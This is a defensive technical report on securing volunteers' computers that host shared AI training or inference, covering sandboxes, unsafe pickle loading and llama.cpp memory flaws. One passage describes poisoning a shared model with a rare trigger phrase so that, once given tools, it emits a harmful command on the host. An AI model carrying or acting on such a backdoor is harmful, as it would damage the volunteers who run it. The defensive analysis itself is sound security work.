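# Protecting the host machines of a volunteer-run AI system from the AI and from participants

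## Volunteer-hosted AI and who can attack its machines

Volunteer-hosted AI means training or running AI on computers that their owners lend to a project, instead of in a data centre under one company's control. It grew out of volunteer computing, in which members of the public let scientists use their desktops and phones when they are idle. The attraction is mostly cost. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) estimates that a large volunteer project costs about $100,000 a year to run, and that renting the same computing power from Amazon would have cost $42 million. Volunteers pay for the machines and the electricity. They also take on a security risk, because they let strangers run programs on their computers for weeks at a time.

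Here, a *host* is a lent computer, together with everything stored on it or reachable from it. A *volunteer* is the owner of a host, paid or unpaid. The *operator* is the person or body that starts a project and runs its central services, if it has any. The *workload* is the project's software, model and data as they run on a host. A *participant* is anyone who contributes machines, code, data, votes or requests. Anderson describes the lent computers, from a project's point of view, as "anonymous and untrusted", and a volunteer could describe everyone else in the system in much the same way.

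### Three ways to lend a computer

BOINC is the software behind most volunteer computing projects. Each project is set up by a research group and has its own central server, which hands out jobs. A volunteer installs the BOINC client and picks one or more projects. The client then contacts each project's server at intervals, downloads a program with its input files, runs it and uploads the output. The client opens every connection, so the home firewall doesn't have to allow incoming ones. The host does not communicate with other volunteers' machines. In 2018 about 700,000 devices were taking part, across some 30 projects. The projects are independent, and each decides which programs to send. Their work is scientific, but the system works the same way whatever a job computes, so it could also distribute jobs that run an AI model.

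Training one model together takes far more contact between machines. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*, plus a program that applies them to text. Training starts from random weights. The program makes a prediction on a batch of text, measures the error, calculates a small change to each weight that should reduce it, and applies those changes. Together, the changes are a *training update*. The finished model is built up from these updates, so anyone who can submit them has some influence over how it behaves. *Poisoning* means submitting training data or updates that make the shared model misbehave.

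A large model does not fit on one home graphics processor (GPU). Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, splits the model into *pipeline stages*, each a run of consecutive layers, and each host holds one stage. A coordinating program called a trainer sends a piece of text to a machine with the first stage, passes the intermediate numbers it returns to a machine with the next stage, and continues through the last stage. Corrections then pass back through the same machines, and each machine uses them to adjust its own weights. Several machines hold copies of the same stage and train on different text, which makes their weights diverge. To limit this, they average 5% of their weights with one another every 20 steps. If one host submits bad weights, the averaging spreads them, diluted, to every other copy of that stage.

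Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, reported a public run of this design that produced a model of 8.6 billion weights in 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The run used 330 contributor nodes, but Pluralis, the operator, admitted only about 60 at a time. Turnover was constant, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Pluralis kept the first and last of the seven stages for its own machines and placed four more in each of the five middle stages, where contributors supplied most of the machines. Only Pluralis machines averaged the weights.

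Machines that exchange messages directly are called *peers*. In Agora, an admission service first issues each peer a *credential*, a signed, expiring statement that a particular key holder may take part. Peers then find one another through a *distributed hash table*, a directory spread across the peers. Psyche, a comparable system from Nous Research, runs its coordinator on a blockchain, and its contributing machines send compressed updates to each other. Its developers plan to catch bad updates by duplicating work and comparing the results. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* calls a practical implementation "still an open problem".

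*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes an Open Inference Market, where GPU owners sell inference, the use of a finished model to respond to a prompt. A requester submits a prompt, and a gateway passes it to a worker, a GPU owner's machine. The worker returns an answer, an auditor re-runs a random sample of jobs, and a settler releases the payment after a waiting period. Home workers open an outbound connection to a relay, so they don't need to accept incoming connections from the internet. They can read the prompts they receive, so they would get jobs only from requesters who have agreed to that.

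An early version, BeeNet, was online in October 2026. At its published prices, an owner earns $0.056 per million output tokens (word fragments), but Lin and Zhang calculate that a card answering one request at a time uses $0.078 of electricity to produce them. An owner who cannot keep the card busy with many requests at once loses money, and so has a motive to secretly run a smaller model than the buyer ordered. Their security analysis is about that kind of cheating rather than the worker's own safety.

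### A home PC and the people who could harm it

For example, a volunteer with a single-GPU home PC may intend to lend only the GPU. But the PC also stores tax returns, family photographs and saved browser passwords, and it shares a home network with a laptop, a printer and a backup drive.

How much else the volunteer exposes depends on the arrangement. BOINC and the Open Inference Market need only outgoing connections. Agora also needs incoming ones, so according to Pluralis Research's *Requirements*, the volunteer must open a port on both the PC's firewall and the home router to let other peers connect. The volunteer then downloads the code from GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and runs it. Pluralis Research's *Running Agora* recommends running it in a *container*, which separates programs from one another while they share the host operating system's kernel, its innermost layer. This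 helps protect the photographs but does less for the backup drive, because the launch command that Pluralis Research documents gives the container the host's own network connection, and a program inside can contact whatever the PC can.

The typical machine in Agora's run may not have been a home PC. The system requires 80 GB of main memory, which is a lot for a household machine. Avraham and colleagues found a median of 504 GB among the contributor nodes, which suggests servers and rented machines. Pluralis tells volunteers without suitable hardware that they can rent a GPU by the hour from a cloud company. A rented machine with nothing personal on it is a much safer host than a home PC.

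Five parties could harm a host machine. The table lists a route of attack for each and the measures against it. A *sandbox* is any mechanism that limits which files, devices and networks a program can reach; containers are one type. *Code signing* means attaching a cryptographic signature to software so that a host can check which key signed it.

| Who | Route to the home PC | Measures the volunteer can take | Measures only the operator can take |
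|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sends a program that reads private files, or a faulty one that deletes them | Run the workload in a sandbox | Test programs before release |
| Impostor | Sets up a look-alike server, or breaks into the real one and swaps the program | Install official software and check the project's address | Sign code with a key kept off the network |
| Peer | Sends a message or file that exploits a flaw in the project's software | Run the workload in a sandbox; close the port when not lending | Screen who joins; write software that treats incoming data only as data |
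| Code contributor | Gets a harmful change into code that every host later installs | Read the source and compile it, where the project publishes it | Review every change before signing it |
| The model itself | Produces a command that a program on the host carries out | Refuse workloads with tools, or confine the tools in a sandbox | Ship the model without tools, or with very narrow ones |

Even honest operators belong in the table. In BOINC's *Security issues in volunteer computing*, Anderson's list of attacks includes projects that steal files on purpose and projects that delete them by accident. BOINC addresses both by running each project's programs under a special user account with no access to anyone else's files. The documentation is inconsistent about where this happens automatically. Anderson says the Windows and Mac installers set it up, while BOINC's *Security* lists Mac OS X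 and some versions for Linux, and advises owners to check their own exposure. That advice is sound, because wrongly assuming there is a sandbox is worse than knowing there isn't one.

Avraham and colleagues stress that Agora's operator has no privileged channel into a contributor's machine. This is true of remote login, but it offers little reassurance, because the operator's software already runs on the machine and the contributor will probably install the next version too.

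Huntress' *Fake Browser Updates Lead to BOINC Volunteer Computing Software* describes the best-documented impostor case. In July 2024 the security firm found that criminals were using fake browser updates to install BOINC on people's computers without their knowledge. The copies were genuine and carried a valid signature, but the criminals had set them to connect to two servers posing as Rosetta@home, a real research project. On 15 July those servers had about 10,000 machines attached. Such a server can collect information about a host and send it any program to run. Huntress saw no tasks go out, and the purpose remains unclear. It advised companies to watch for BOINC installations, especially ones running under another program's name. These victims were not volunteers, and their machines had been compromised before BOINC was installed. But the case shows that a valid signature on the client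 confirms the software is genuine without establishing who controls the server it connects to. Signing the jobs would not have helped either, because whoever sets up a BOINC project holds its signing key.

Agora's credential lets a machine turn away peers who never passed admission, but it doesn't show what an admitted peer intends. In May 2026, Pluralis Research's *Overview* of the system still listed defence against peers who join to disrupt training as future work, marked "not yet implemented".

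Code contributors are easy to overlook as a threat because most of them help the project. Volunteers for SETI@home, a search for radio signals from other civilisations, wrote faster versions of its programs for particular chips, and Anderson reports that the project later adopted many of them. If any of those versions had contained harmful code and passed review, ordinary volunteers would have received it signed by the project.

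### The host and the computation

An attack on the *computation* harms the project's work by falsifying results, poisoning the model, or stealing prompts or weights, while an attack on the *host* harms the volunteer through the PC's files, passwords, devices and network connection. Only three of the nine kinds of attack on BOINC's list affect volunteers' machines. These are a malicious program from an intruder and two kinds of abuse by a project. The others concern results, credit for work done, account details, project files and the operator's servers.

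A defence against dishonest volunteers can be useless against a malicious program, and vice versa. BOINC's main check on results is to send the same job to two unrelated computers and accept the output if they agree. This works well against a volunteer who makes up numbers, but it doesn't detect a program that copies saved passwords while it calculates, because both computers still return the correct answer. The sandbox can keep the program away from the tax returns, but it doesn't stop the PC's owner from sending back invented results.

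Still, an attack on the computation can turn into an attack on the host in at least three ways.

A participant could attack a host by poisoning a model that is later given tools. The participant submits updates that teach the model to answer some rare phrase with a harmful command. Ordinary tests never contain the phrase, so the model passes them. If the model only returns text, the harm is limited to a bad answer. But if a volunteer runs the finished model inside a program that lets it execute commands, a prompt containing the phrase makes the model produce the command, and the program runs it with whatever permissions it has on the PC. Avraham and colleagues name poisoning of the shared model as a danger. In their run, it could not have reached a host this way, because Agora's contributors only do arithmetic on one stage and nothing on the host acts on what the model writes.

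A malicious data file can be an easier way to reach a host. Projects tend to guard data less carefully than programs because they assume data cannot do anything, which is not true of every file. Anderson gives an example from BOINC, which can run jobs in a *virtual machine*. This is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a program called a hypervisor. Its disk image normally counts as part of the signed program, but a project may send it as a job's input instead to avoid signing it by hand. Input files carry no signature, so an intruder on the project's server could substitute another image, and hosts would start it. Anderson considers the danger small because the virtual machine can open no files on the host except its own inputs and outputs. This seems right for the tax returns, so long as the hypervisor has no flaw. But his argument covers only files, and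 a virtual machine with network access may still be able to contact the backup drive.

A stolen signing key would cause the widest damage. BOINC clients accept a project's program only if it carries the project's signature, so an attacker who breaks into the server still can't spread malicious software without the key. Anderson recommends keeping the key on an offline computer and carrying files to it by hand, for instance on a USB drive. Whoever obtains the key can sign anything. Because BOINC normally gives new jobs to the latest version of a program, hosts would fetch the attacker's version when they asked for work. It would pass every check, leaving each volunteer's sandbox as the only remaining barrier. An attacker might want the key only to falsify a project's results, but could also use it to run programs on the hosts.

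### What a volunteer can do alone

The volunteer's own measures consist of choosing what to run and limiting what it can access. BOINC advises volunteers to install an official build, which carries the University of California's signature, or to compile the client from source. For projects that publish their source code, BOINC also lets volunteers compile the scientific programs themselves and refuse the ready-made ones. Anderson gives security as one reason for this feature. It protects only volunteers who read the code or trust someone else to have read it, and few people will do that for every new version.

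Limiting the workload is more realistic. The owner of the home PC can run the workload under a separate user account, in a container or in a virtual machine, cap its disk and memory use, and move the laptop and the backup drive to a different network. The owner needs no one's permission to do this, and it works about equally well whichever of the five parties is hostile, since a sandbox restricts a program the same way whoever sent it. The weakness is that the workload still needs some access to do its job. An Agora node, for example, needs a GPU and an open port.

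Volunteers depend on the operator to protect the signing key, secure the servers, review code before release, screen participants and compare their results, because only the operator can do these things. In BOINC's *Server security* (2026), Anderson warns operators that a project that neglects this work could, in the worst case, spread malicious software to large numbers of computers. Volunteers cannot check whether a project keeps its key off the network, so they would be safer setting up the sandbox as though it did not.

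## Accepting data from strangers without running their code

A host that takes part in a shared computation has to accept data from people its owner cannot vet. An Agora node, for example, does little except receive numbers over the network, calculate with them and send back the results. The aim is that hostile data can at worst produce a wrong result and can never run as code on the host.

To reduce the risk of a host running a stranger's code, developers can list every input the host receives, choose a format for each one that cannot hold instructions, check each input's size before reserving memory for it, and then restrict who can connect. The developers are responsible for the first three steps, while the volunteer has some control over the fourth.

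The table lists the usual inputs. A *tensor* is an array of numbers with one or more dimensions. A *digest* is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Input | What it should contain | When the host should refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A known set of tensors | The digest differs from the expected one, or a tensor has the wrong size |
| Tensors from peers | One tensor of the shape the host is waiting for | The length is wrong, or some values are not ordinary numbers |
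| Job files | Text or numbers for an approved program to read | The file is larger than the job allows, or is itself something the host would start, such as a disk image |
| Configuration | A short list of named settings | A setting is unknown, or its value names a command or a file outside the project's folder |
| Directory records | A peer's key, network address and expiry date | The record has expired, lacks a valid signature or gives an address inside the home network |

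A hostile directory record could list the address of the volunteer's own backup drive as a peer's address, and the host would then try to contact the drive. For weights, Lin and Zhang put the model's digest in a job description that the gateway signs before sending out the work. A worker can compare that digest with the digest of the file on its disk. A match shows that the worker has the file the gateway meant, though the file could still be harmful.

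### Why loading a pickle can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save an object to a file and load it again. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has long used it for model files.

A pickle is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Most of the instructions place a number or a piece of text on a pile. Some objects are too complicated to rebuild that way, so the format also has an instruction that looks up a function by name and another that calls it with values from the pile. By default, a pickle can call almost any function on the machine, including one that starts another program. Python makes the call while it is still loading the file, so a host that waits to inspect the loaded object is too late to prevent it.

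Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has no such instructions. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is plain structured text that lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the start and end positions of its data. The rest of the file is the numbers. A loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and nothing in the file can make it call a function. The format also limits the header to 100 MB and requires the positions to cover the data without gaps or overlaps.

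Using safetensors removes one danger, but a poisoned model is still poisoned in that format. Some models also come with Python files that certain loading tools will run if the user agrees, so a safe weights file doesn't make the whole download safe. Converting older pickle files means loading them once, which the operator should do on an isolated machine rather than leave to every volunteer.

PyTorch's developers tried to make pickle itself safer by adding a restricted loading mode, which the user switches on with the setting `weights_only=True`. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*, the mode was meant to admit only simple types such as tensors, dictionaries and lists. PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe. But a researcher showed that a model file could still run commands with the setting on, as the advisory in OSV's *PyTorch*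 explains. OSV is a public database of flaws in open-source software. Its entry OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), published on 18 April 2025, lists version 2.5.1 and everything earlier as affected and version 2.6.0 as repaired. (A CVE number identifies one publicly reported flaw.)

Even people who had followed the official advice were at risk. A filter on pickle has to block every way a file can trigger a function call, and missing one is enough to let an attack through. Safetensors files can't trigger function calls, so they don't need such a filter. A volunteer whose project uses PyTorch should check that the project's PyTorch version is 2.6.0 or later, but a project that designs its own file exchange has little reason to accept pickles from strangers.

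### How projects copied an unsafe message reader

Pickles also travel in network messages, where they are harder to notice because there is no file to see. In 2024 Oligo Security examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its language models. Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a networking library, using a convenience function that passes whatever arrives to pickle. The connection required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run a program on the machine.

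Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical code in several other programs that serve AI models: vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (November 2025) gives Meta's flaw as the root cause. Oligo Security found Meta's flaw first, but the specific copying it describes starts with vLLM, so the code may not have started at Meta.

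The developers chose different fixes. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a plain text format, and Modular replaced it with msgpack, a compact format for simple data. The vLLM project switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. Nvidia added an HMAC, a code calculated from the message and a secret key, so that TensorRT-LLM can reject messages from anyone without the key. At the time of the report, SGLang was only partly fixed, and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research system with the same flaw, had no fix.

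Replacing pickle is the much better repair for volunteer-hosted AI, because it protects the host whoever holds the key. Nvidia's approach suits a data centre, where one company owns every machine that holds the key. In a volunteer network, the operator would have to give the key to every participant, including any hostile ones, who could still send a pickle that runs a program.

Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI services. The number of machines with this flaw may be smaller, because ZeroMQ can also carry safe formats. Still, many owners had exposed a channel that its developers probably expected only trusted machines to use.

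### Checking the size before reserving memory

A safe format still leaves the sender in control of how much data arrives. Suppose a host is waiting for a tensor of 4,096 by 5,120 numbers, each 16 bits long. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so the data must occupy

4,096 × 5,120 × 2 = 41,943,040 bytes.

The host can calculate this length before the message arrives, because the model's design, which came with the project's software, determines the shape. It compares the result with the length the sender states. If they differ, even by one byte, the host closes the connection without reserving any memory. If they match, it reads exactly 41,943,040 bytes and stops, since a sender can state one length and transmit another.

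It matters where the host gets the expected shape. If it takes the shape from the message, the check shows only that the sender's data matches the sender's own description of it.

If the software has to accept several shapes, for instance because prompts vary in length, it needs an upper limit for each dimension and must multiply the dimensions safely. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and a result that doesn't fit wraps round to a smaller one. With 32 bits, the largest value is 4,294,967,295. A tensor of 65,536 by 65,537 one-byte numbers needs slightly more bytes than that, so the calculation gives 65,536 instead of about 4.3 billion. A program that uses this result reserves far too little memory and then writes past the end of it. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298* describes an error of this kind in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers.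 The function that calculates a tensor's size could overflow and return a much smaller number, so a malicious model file could pass the memory check. Builds before b7824 have the flaw.

A training system that exchanges compressed updates, as Psyche does, should limit their size after expansion as well as before, because a small message can expand into an enormous one. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) describes an example in Ollama, a program that downloads models and runs them locally. Ollama read replies from a model registry without a size limit, so a malicious registry could send compressed data that expanded until the computer ran out of memory.

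The host should also check the numbers for two special values, "infinity" and "not a number". Arithmetic with either usually produces another of these values, so one bad entry can spoil an average that many machines share. Every other pair of bytes is a valid 16-bit number, and neither check shows whether an honest participant calculated it.

### When the program that reads the data is faulty

Data can cause code to run even if its format contains no instructions, because the program that reads it may have a *memory-safety* fault. Programs written in C and C++ reserve, use and release blocks of memory themselves, and in most cases nothing stops them from using the wrong part of memory.

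An *out-of-bounds read* happens when a program reads past the end of its block of memory, which can reveal passwords or other people's prompts stored nearby. An *out-of-bounds write* changes whatever lies past the end of the block. That may include the address of the next piece of code to run, which can let the sender of the data control what the computer does next. A *use-after-free* happens when a program releases a block but keeps using it, even though the block may now hold other data. Rust and Python prevent most of these errors, but AI software usually relies on C or C++ code for speed.

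Llama.cpp matters here because many other programs contain it, including Ollama and LM Studio. Its model files use the GGUF format, which, like safetensors, has a header that describes the tensors. Llama.cpp uses this header to decide how much memory to reserve and how far to read. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* reported faults caused by insufficient checking of these files, and the developers fixed those faults in January 2024. Oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) described further faults in the GGUF readers, including a missing upper limit on one header value, out-of-bounds reads and memory exhaustion, so the 2024 fixes evidently hadn't covered every field.

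In August 2026, Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera presented ten more llama.cpp flaws at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference. Their *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (2026) covers three places where outside data reaches manually managed memory: the header of a model file, the interface for Android apps, and llama-server, a web server that lets other programs use the model. On Android, they ran code with the app's permissions.

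The two most severe flaws are in a llama-server option that unloads the model after a period without requests. A volunteer might well want this option because it frees the GPU for their own use. If a request is still in progress when the model unloads, the server can keep using memory it has just released. According to VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), the official record of one of the flaws, a remote attacker can run any code without logging in. Tokarev and Itach had only got the server to read from an address they controlled, about once in 100 attempts, and they say that running code would take further steps. Leaving the option off avoids both flaws.

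Llama.cpp's remote-computation server, usually called the RPC server, lets one computer lend its GPU to another over a network, which is close to what volunteer hosting does. It is also the part of llama.cpp that a volunteer should be most reluctant to run. Exploit Intel's *Georgi Gerganov* lists two flaws from 2024 in how the server handled incoming descriptions of tensors. In April 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) described a worse one. If a certain field in the message was zero, the server skipped its checks on memory limits, so anyone able to connect could read and change its memory and run code. The developers fixed that error, but Debian's *CVE-2026-78147* describes another in the same function that the fix didn't cover. The report of this second error to llama.cpp's developers closed automatically because nobody had acted on it.

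The table gives each flaw's repair status where a source reports it. Llama.cpp numbers its builds in order, so b8492 is newer than b7824.

| Flaw in llama.cpp | Repair status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor size overflows (CVE-2026-33298) | Repaired in b7824 | Vulners |
| Sleep option in llama-server (CVE-2026-43631 and 43632) | Unrepaired in b9445 on 1 June 2026 | Tokarev and Itach |
| Unchecked multiplication when reserving memory for a batch (CVE-2026-43627) | Unrepaired on 1 June 2026 | Tokarev and Itach |
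| Overflow when restoring a saved session (CVE-2026-43629) | Unrepaired on 1 June 2026 | Tokarev and Itach |
| Out-of-bounds read in saved data (CVE-2026-43630) | Repaired in gguf-v0.19.0 | Tokarev and Itach |
| Android interface | Partly repaired from b7446 | Tokarev and Itach |
| RPC server, unsafe number type (CVE-2024-42477) | Repaired in b3561 | Exploit Intel |
| RPC server, skipped memory checks (CVE-2026-34159) | Repaired in b8492 | NVD |
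| RPC server, unchecked operation (CVE-2026-78147) | Unrepaired in Debian's package | Debian |

Five of the ten DEF CON flaws were still unrepaired in June. Tokarev and Itach had reported the first of the ten in July 2025, and the project closed several of their reports without a repair, so they published their own patches for the remaining five. VulnCheck's record of one flaw lists builds up to b9060 as affected, but only because b9060 was the latest build when VulnCheck described the flaw. The researchers still found it in b9445. Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* gives the status of a later package as "undetermined".

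llama.cpp's developers call the RPC server "fragile and insecure" in the project's *README.md* and tell users never to run it on an open network. In *SECURITY.md*, they give the same advice about llama-server and recommend a sandbox for running models. *Root Cause*, a security analysis of the RPC server, found the message-handling code mostly sound and considered the design the larger problem, because the server has no login and no sandbox of its own. The analysis also noted that the project's public *fuzzing* tests, which feed a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it crashes, left out the RPC server. Any operator who plans to connect strangers' machines should fuzz every message reader before release. Fuzzing will not find every fault, so the host still needs a sandbox.

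### How many AI servers are open to strangers

Most of these flaws are dangerous only if an attacker can reach the program, and many owners make that easy. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the network, and it requires no login. If the port is reachable from the internet, anyone can use the owner's models, copy them or add new ones.

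Several groups published counts of exposed servers in 2026, and their totals measure different things:

- Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of various kinds, and only 2% had a login at the web level, as Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reported in September.
- Rapid7, a security company, found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.
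- SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys saw 175,108 different Ollama hosts, but over 293 days of scanning in 2025.

The last figure is so much larger mainly because it is cumulative. In SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while a stable core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. The researchers placed 56% of the hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Under a different classification, telecom and residential networks made up 32%. Either way, many of the hosts were probably in people's homes. Exposure also seems to be rising. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026), published in July, reported that increase in exposed AI tools over nine months.

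Rapid7's scan gives the best indication of what happens to such machines. On 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%), the list of installed models showed signs of a stranger's access. On 3,091 of those 4,209, the signs were marker entries, some with the server's own address in the name. The true share could well be higher, because someone who only uses an existing model adds nothing to the list.

Strangers also find new servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request came within five hours, and the decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters of these only gathered information, for example by asking which models were installed. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes real attacks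 on exposed AI systems in which intruders stole passwords and access keys and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

### Open ports and relays

A volunteer who opens a port should therefore expect strangers to find it on the first day. The software behind it should check each peer's credential before it reads anything else. The code that reads the credential still has to accept bytes from anyone on the internet, so it should be short and enforce a strict size limit. A firewall that admits only listed addresses would be stronger, but it is hard to maintain in a system like Agora, which had 669 arrivals in 40 days, or about 17 a day.

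Alternatively, the host can make only outgoing connections, as in BOINC and the Open Inference Market. The router accepts replies on connections the host opened and rejects other incoming traffic, so someone scanning the internet finds no port to attack. In the Open Inference Market, a machine on the public internet called a *relay* passes messages between a home worker and the rest of the system.

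| | Open incoming port | Outgoing connection to a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send the host a first message | Anyone on the internet | The relay, and whoever it lets through |
| Who learns the home address | Every peer, and anyone scanning | The relay |
| What a failure interrupts | Usually one connection | Every host that uses the relay |
| Speed | Direct | Slower, since all data make an extra stop |

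If the worker encrypts its messages only as far as the relay, whoever runs the relay can read every prompt, answer and tensor. End-to-end encryption between the worker and the gateway prevents this, but the relay's operator can still see the home address, the hours when the host is online, and the size and timing of each message. A steady stream of messages slightly over 41,943,040 bytes, for example, would suggest which model the host is working on.

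Lin and Zhang say their relay forwards authenticated traffic. Authentication lets the receiver detect messages that the relay has changed or invented, but it doesn't hide their contents. To keep messages private from its relay, a project also needs end-to-end encryption.

Even if messages are encrypted, a relay can delay them, drop them or cut off a host, which can cost the host's owner money in a paid system. If a worker's answer never arrives, the Open Inference Market treats the job as aborted or disputed instead of paying for it. In Lin and Zhang's design, a worker can raise a dispute using its signed job description and proof of completion if the gateway refuses to sign for the work. But the same relay could drop the dispute too, so workers need a second relay or another way to reach the operator.

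For a home PC, an outgoing connection to a relay is usually the better choice if the delay is acceptable. It greatly reduces the number of people who can send the host anything, but it doesn't make their messages safe. A hostile participant's tensor can still arrive through an uncompromised relay, and an intruder who takes over the relay can send messages to every connected host. The host should check the format and size of data from a relay as strictly as it would on an open port.

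## Isolating the workload from the host machine

Checking the format and size of every message protects a host from strangers' data, but not from the project's own software. If that software is hostile, or a peer takes control of it through an undiscovered fault, the sandbox determines what it can reach.

A program can calculate on its own, but to open a file, send a message or use the GPU, it must make a *system call*, a request to the operating system's kernel. The kernel controls the whole PC, so a program can take over the PC by exploiting a fault in how the kernel handles a request. Sandboxes differ mainly in which requests they allow and which kernel handles them.

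### User accounts and containers

The weakest option is a separate user account, as in BOINC, which keeps the workload out of the volunteer's own files. The GPU works normally and the workload runs at full speed. But the workload still shares the kernel, the GPU driver and the network connection with everything else on the PC. It can also read any file that is open to all accounts, which can be more than the owner expects. For example, until 2021, Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, made new home directories readable by every account.

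A container gives the workload its own view of the file system. The owner's tax returns, for example, are absent from that view, so a wrong permission on their folder doesn't expose them to the workload. But the container shares the host's kernel, and one flaw in the kernel can expose the whole PC. Owners also weaken containers through bad settings, usually by sharing the home directory with the container, running it with administrator rights, or giving it access to the container engine's control channel, through which a program can start a second container with no restrictions.

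gVisor, a sandbox from Google, adds a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program with few rights. It answers most of the workload's system calls itself and passes only a small set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker would usually need one flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel. Each system call takes longer, which slows programs that open thousands of files but has little effect on long calculations. gVisor supports many NVIDIA GPUs, but it forwards GPU requests to the host's own driver, so a flaw in the driver can still expose the PC.

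Intercepting system calls is a much older idea than gVisor. *The Entropia Virtual Machine for Desktop Grids* (Calder, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes a commercial system that ran jobs on a company's office PCs while employees used them. Although called a virtual machine, it had no second kernel. A driver inside Windows checked each job's requests to open files, change system settings or start other programs. A second layer modified the job's code to redirect less dangerous calls. The designers didn't rely on that layer for security, because a malicious job could search its memory for the original routines and call them directly.

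If an Entropia job tried to write to the Program Files folder, the system sent the data to a private folder instead, so the PC was unchanged after the job. Jobs normally had no network access, but a job that needed a database could connect to only that database's address. In tests on four scientific programs, the sandbox added at most 6% to the running time.

Entropia also stopped all programs except Java from creating new code while they ran, because Java needs to do this to work well. AI software often compiles GPU code during a run, so its sandbox would probably need a similar exception.

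### Virtual machines and separate computers

In a virtual machine, the workload's system calls go to the virtual machine's own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel doesn't control the host. To reach photographs stored on the host, the program would also have to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in an extra feature such as a shared folder.

Virtual machines have a reputation for being slow, partly because of early measurements. *V-BOINC* (McGilvary, Barker and colleagues, 2013) adapted BOINC to send each volunteer a virtual machine as a 207 MB download. A second BOINC client inside the virtual machine fetched the scientific jobs, so a malicious job would have been confined there. On an office PC with 3.8 GB of memory, most of the six benchmarks ran more slowly in the virtual machine than under ordinary BOINC, although one that created a 5 GB file ran faster. A statistics job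 took about twice as long to load its data and three times as long to run.

V-BOINC's own software added almost nothing to these times, so nearly all of the slowdown came from virtualization. Some of it occurred because the virtual machine could use only 2.9 GB of memory. Adjusting for this limit reduced the gap in the memory benchmark from about 190 seconds to about 160.

These figures are a poor guide to AI work today because V-BOINC ran on a processor from 2011 and didn't use a GPU. In AI training, the GPU does most of the arithmetic with almost no involvement from the hypervisor, so the slowdown should be far smaller. The volunteer can measure it by timing a few hundred training steps with and without the virtual machine.

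There are two ways to give a virtual machine a GPU. With *passthrough*, the hypervisor assigns the whole card to the virtual machine, and the GPU driver runs inside it. The PC then needs other graphics hardware for its own screen, such as the graphics built into many processors. The other way is to share the card through the host's driver, as Windows Subsystem for Linux does. This is easier to set up, but the workload can again reach a driver on the host. Windows Subsystem for Linux also gives the virtual machine access to the PC's drives by default, which the volunteer should turn off.

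A dedicated computer gives the strongest isolation. It shares no kernel, driver or disk with the home PC, and the GPU runs at full speed. A hostile program can take over that computer but will find no personal data there, provided the owner never uses the computer for email or saves passwords on it. The program could still attack a laptop or backup drive over the home network, a danger that using a rented machine removes.

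| Option | Still shared with the home PC | What a single flaw can expose | Does a GPU work? | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, GPU driver, network, files open to all accounts | The whole PC, through the kernel or driver | Yes | Negligible |
| Container | Kernel, GPU driver, often the network | The whole PC, through the kernel, driver or container software | Yes, with extra software | Usually small |
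| Container with gVisor | GPU driver and a few kernel functions | The whole PC, through the driver | Yes, with supported NVIDIA drivers | Small for calculation, larger for heavy file use |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | The whole PC, through the hypervisor | Yes, best with passthrough | Up to three times slower in V-BOINC's CPU tests, probably far less for GPU work |
| Dedicated computer | Home network | That computer, and poorly protected devices near it | Yes | None |

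A virtual machine with GPU passthrough is probably the best choice for a home PC that has a second graphics processor. A volunteer whose PC has only one has to use a container, and should be more selective about which projects to join.

### Running the work in a browser

A project can also run its work in a web page. The browser runs the page's code, often compiled to WebAssembly, in a process with very few rights. The page can't open the volunteer's files unless the volunteer selects them, and it can't accept connections from the internet as a server would. It can use the GPU through WebGPU, an interface that checks each request before the driver receives it. The volunteer installs nothing and can stop the work by closing the tab.

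Running the workload in a browser isolates it well and takes very little effort, but it doesn't suit every workload. WebGPU can't run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for GPU programming, which most training software uses. A project that depends on CUDA would have to rewrite its GPU code, and the new code might be slower. Browsers also limit how much memory a page can use. The approach makes most sense for small inference jobs.

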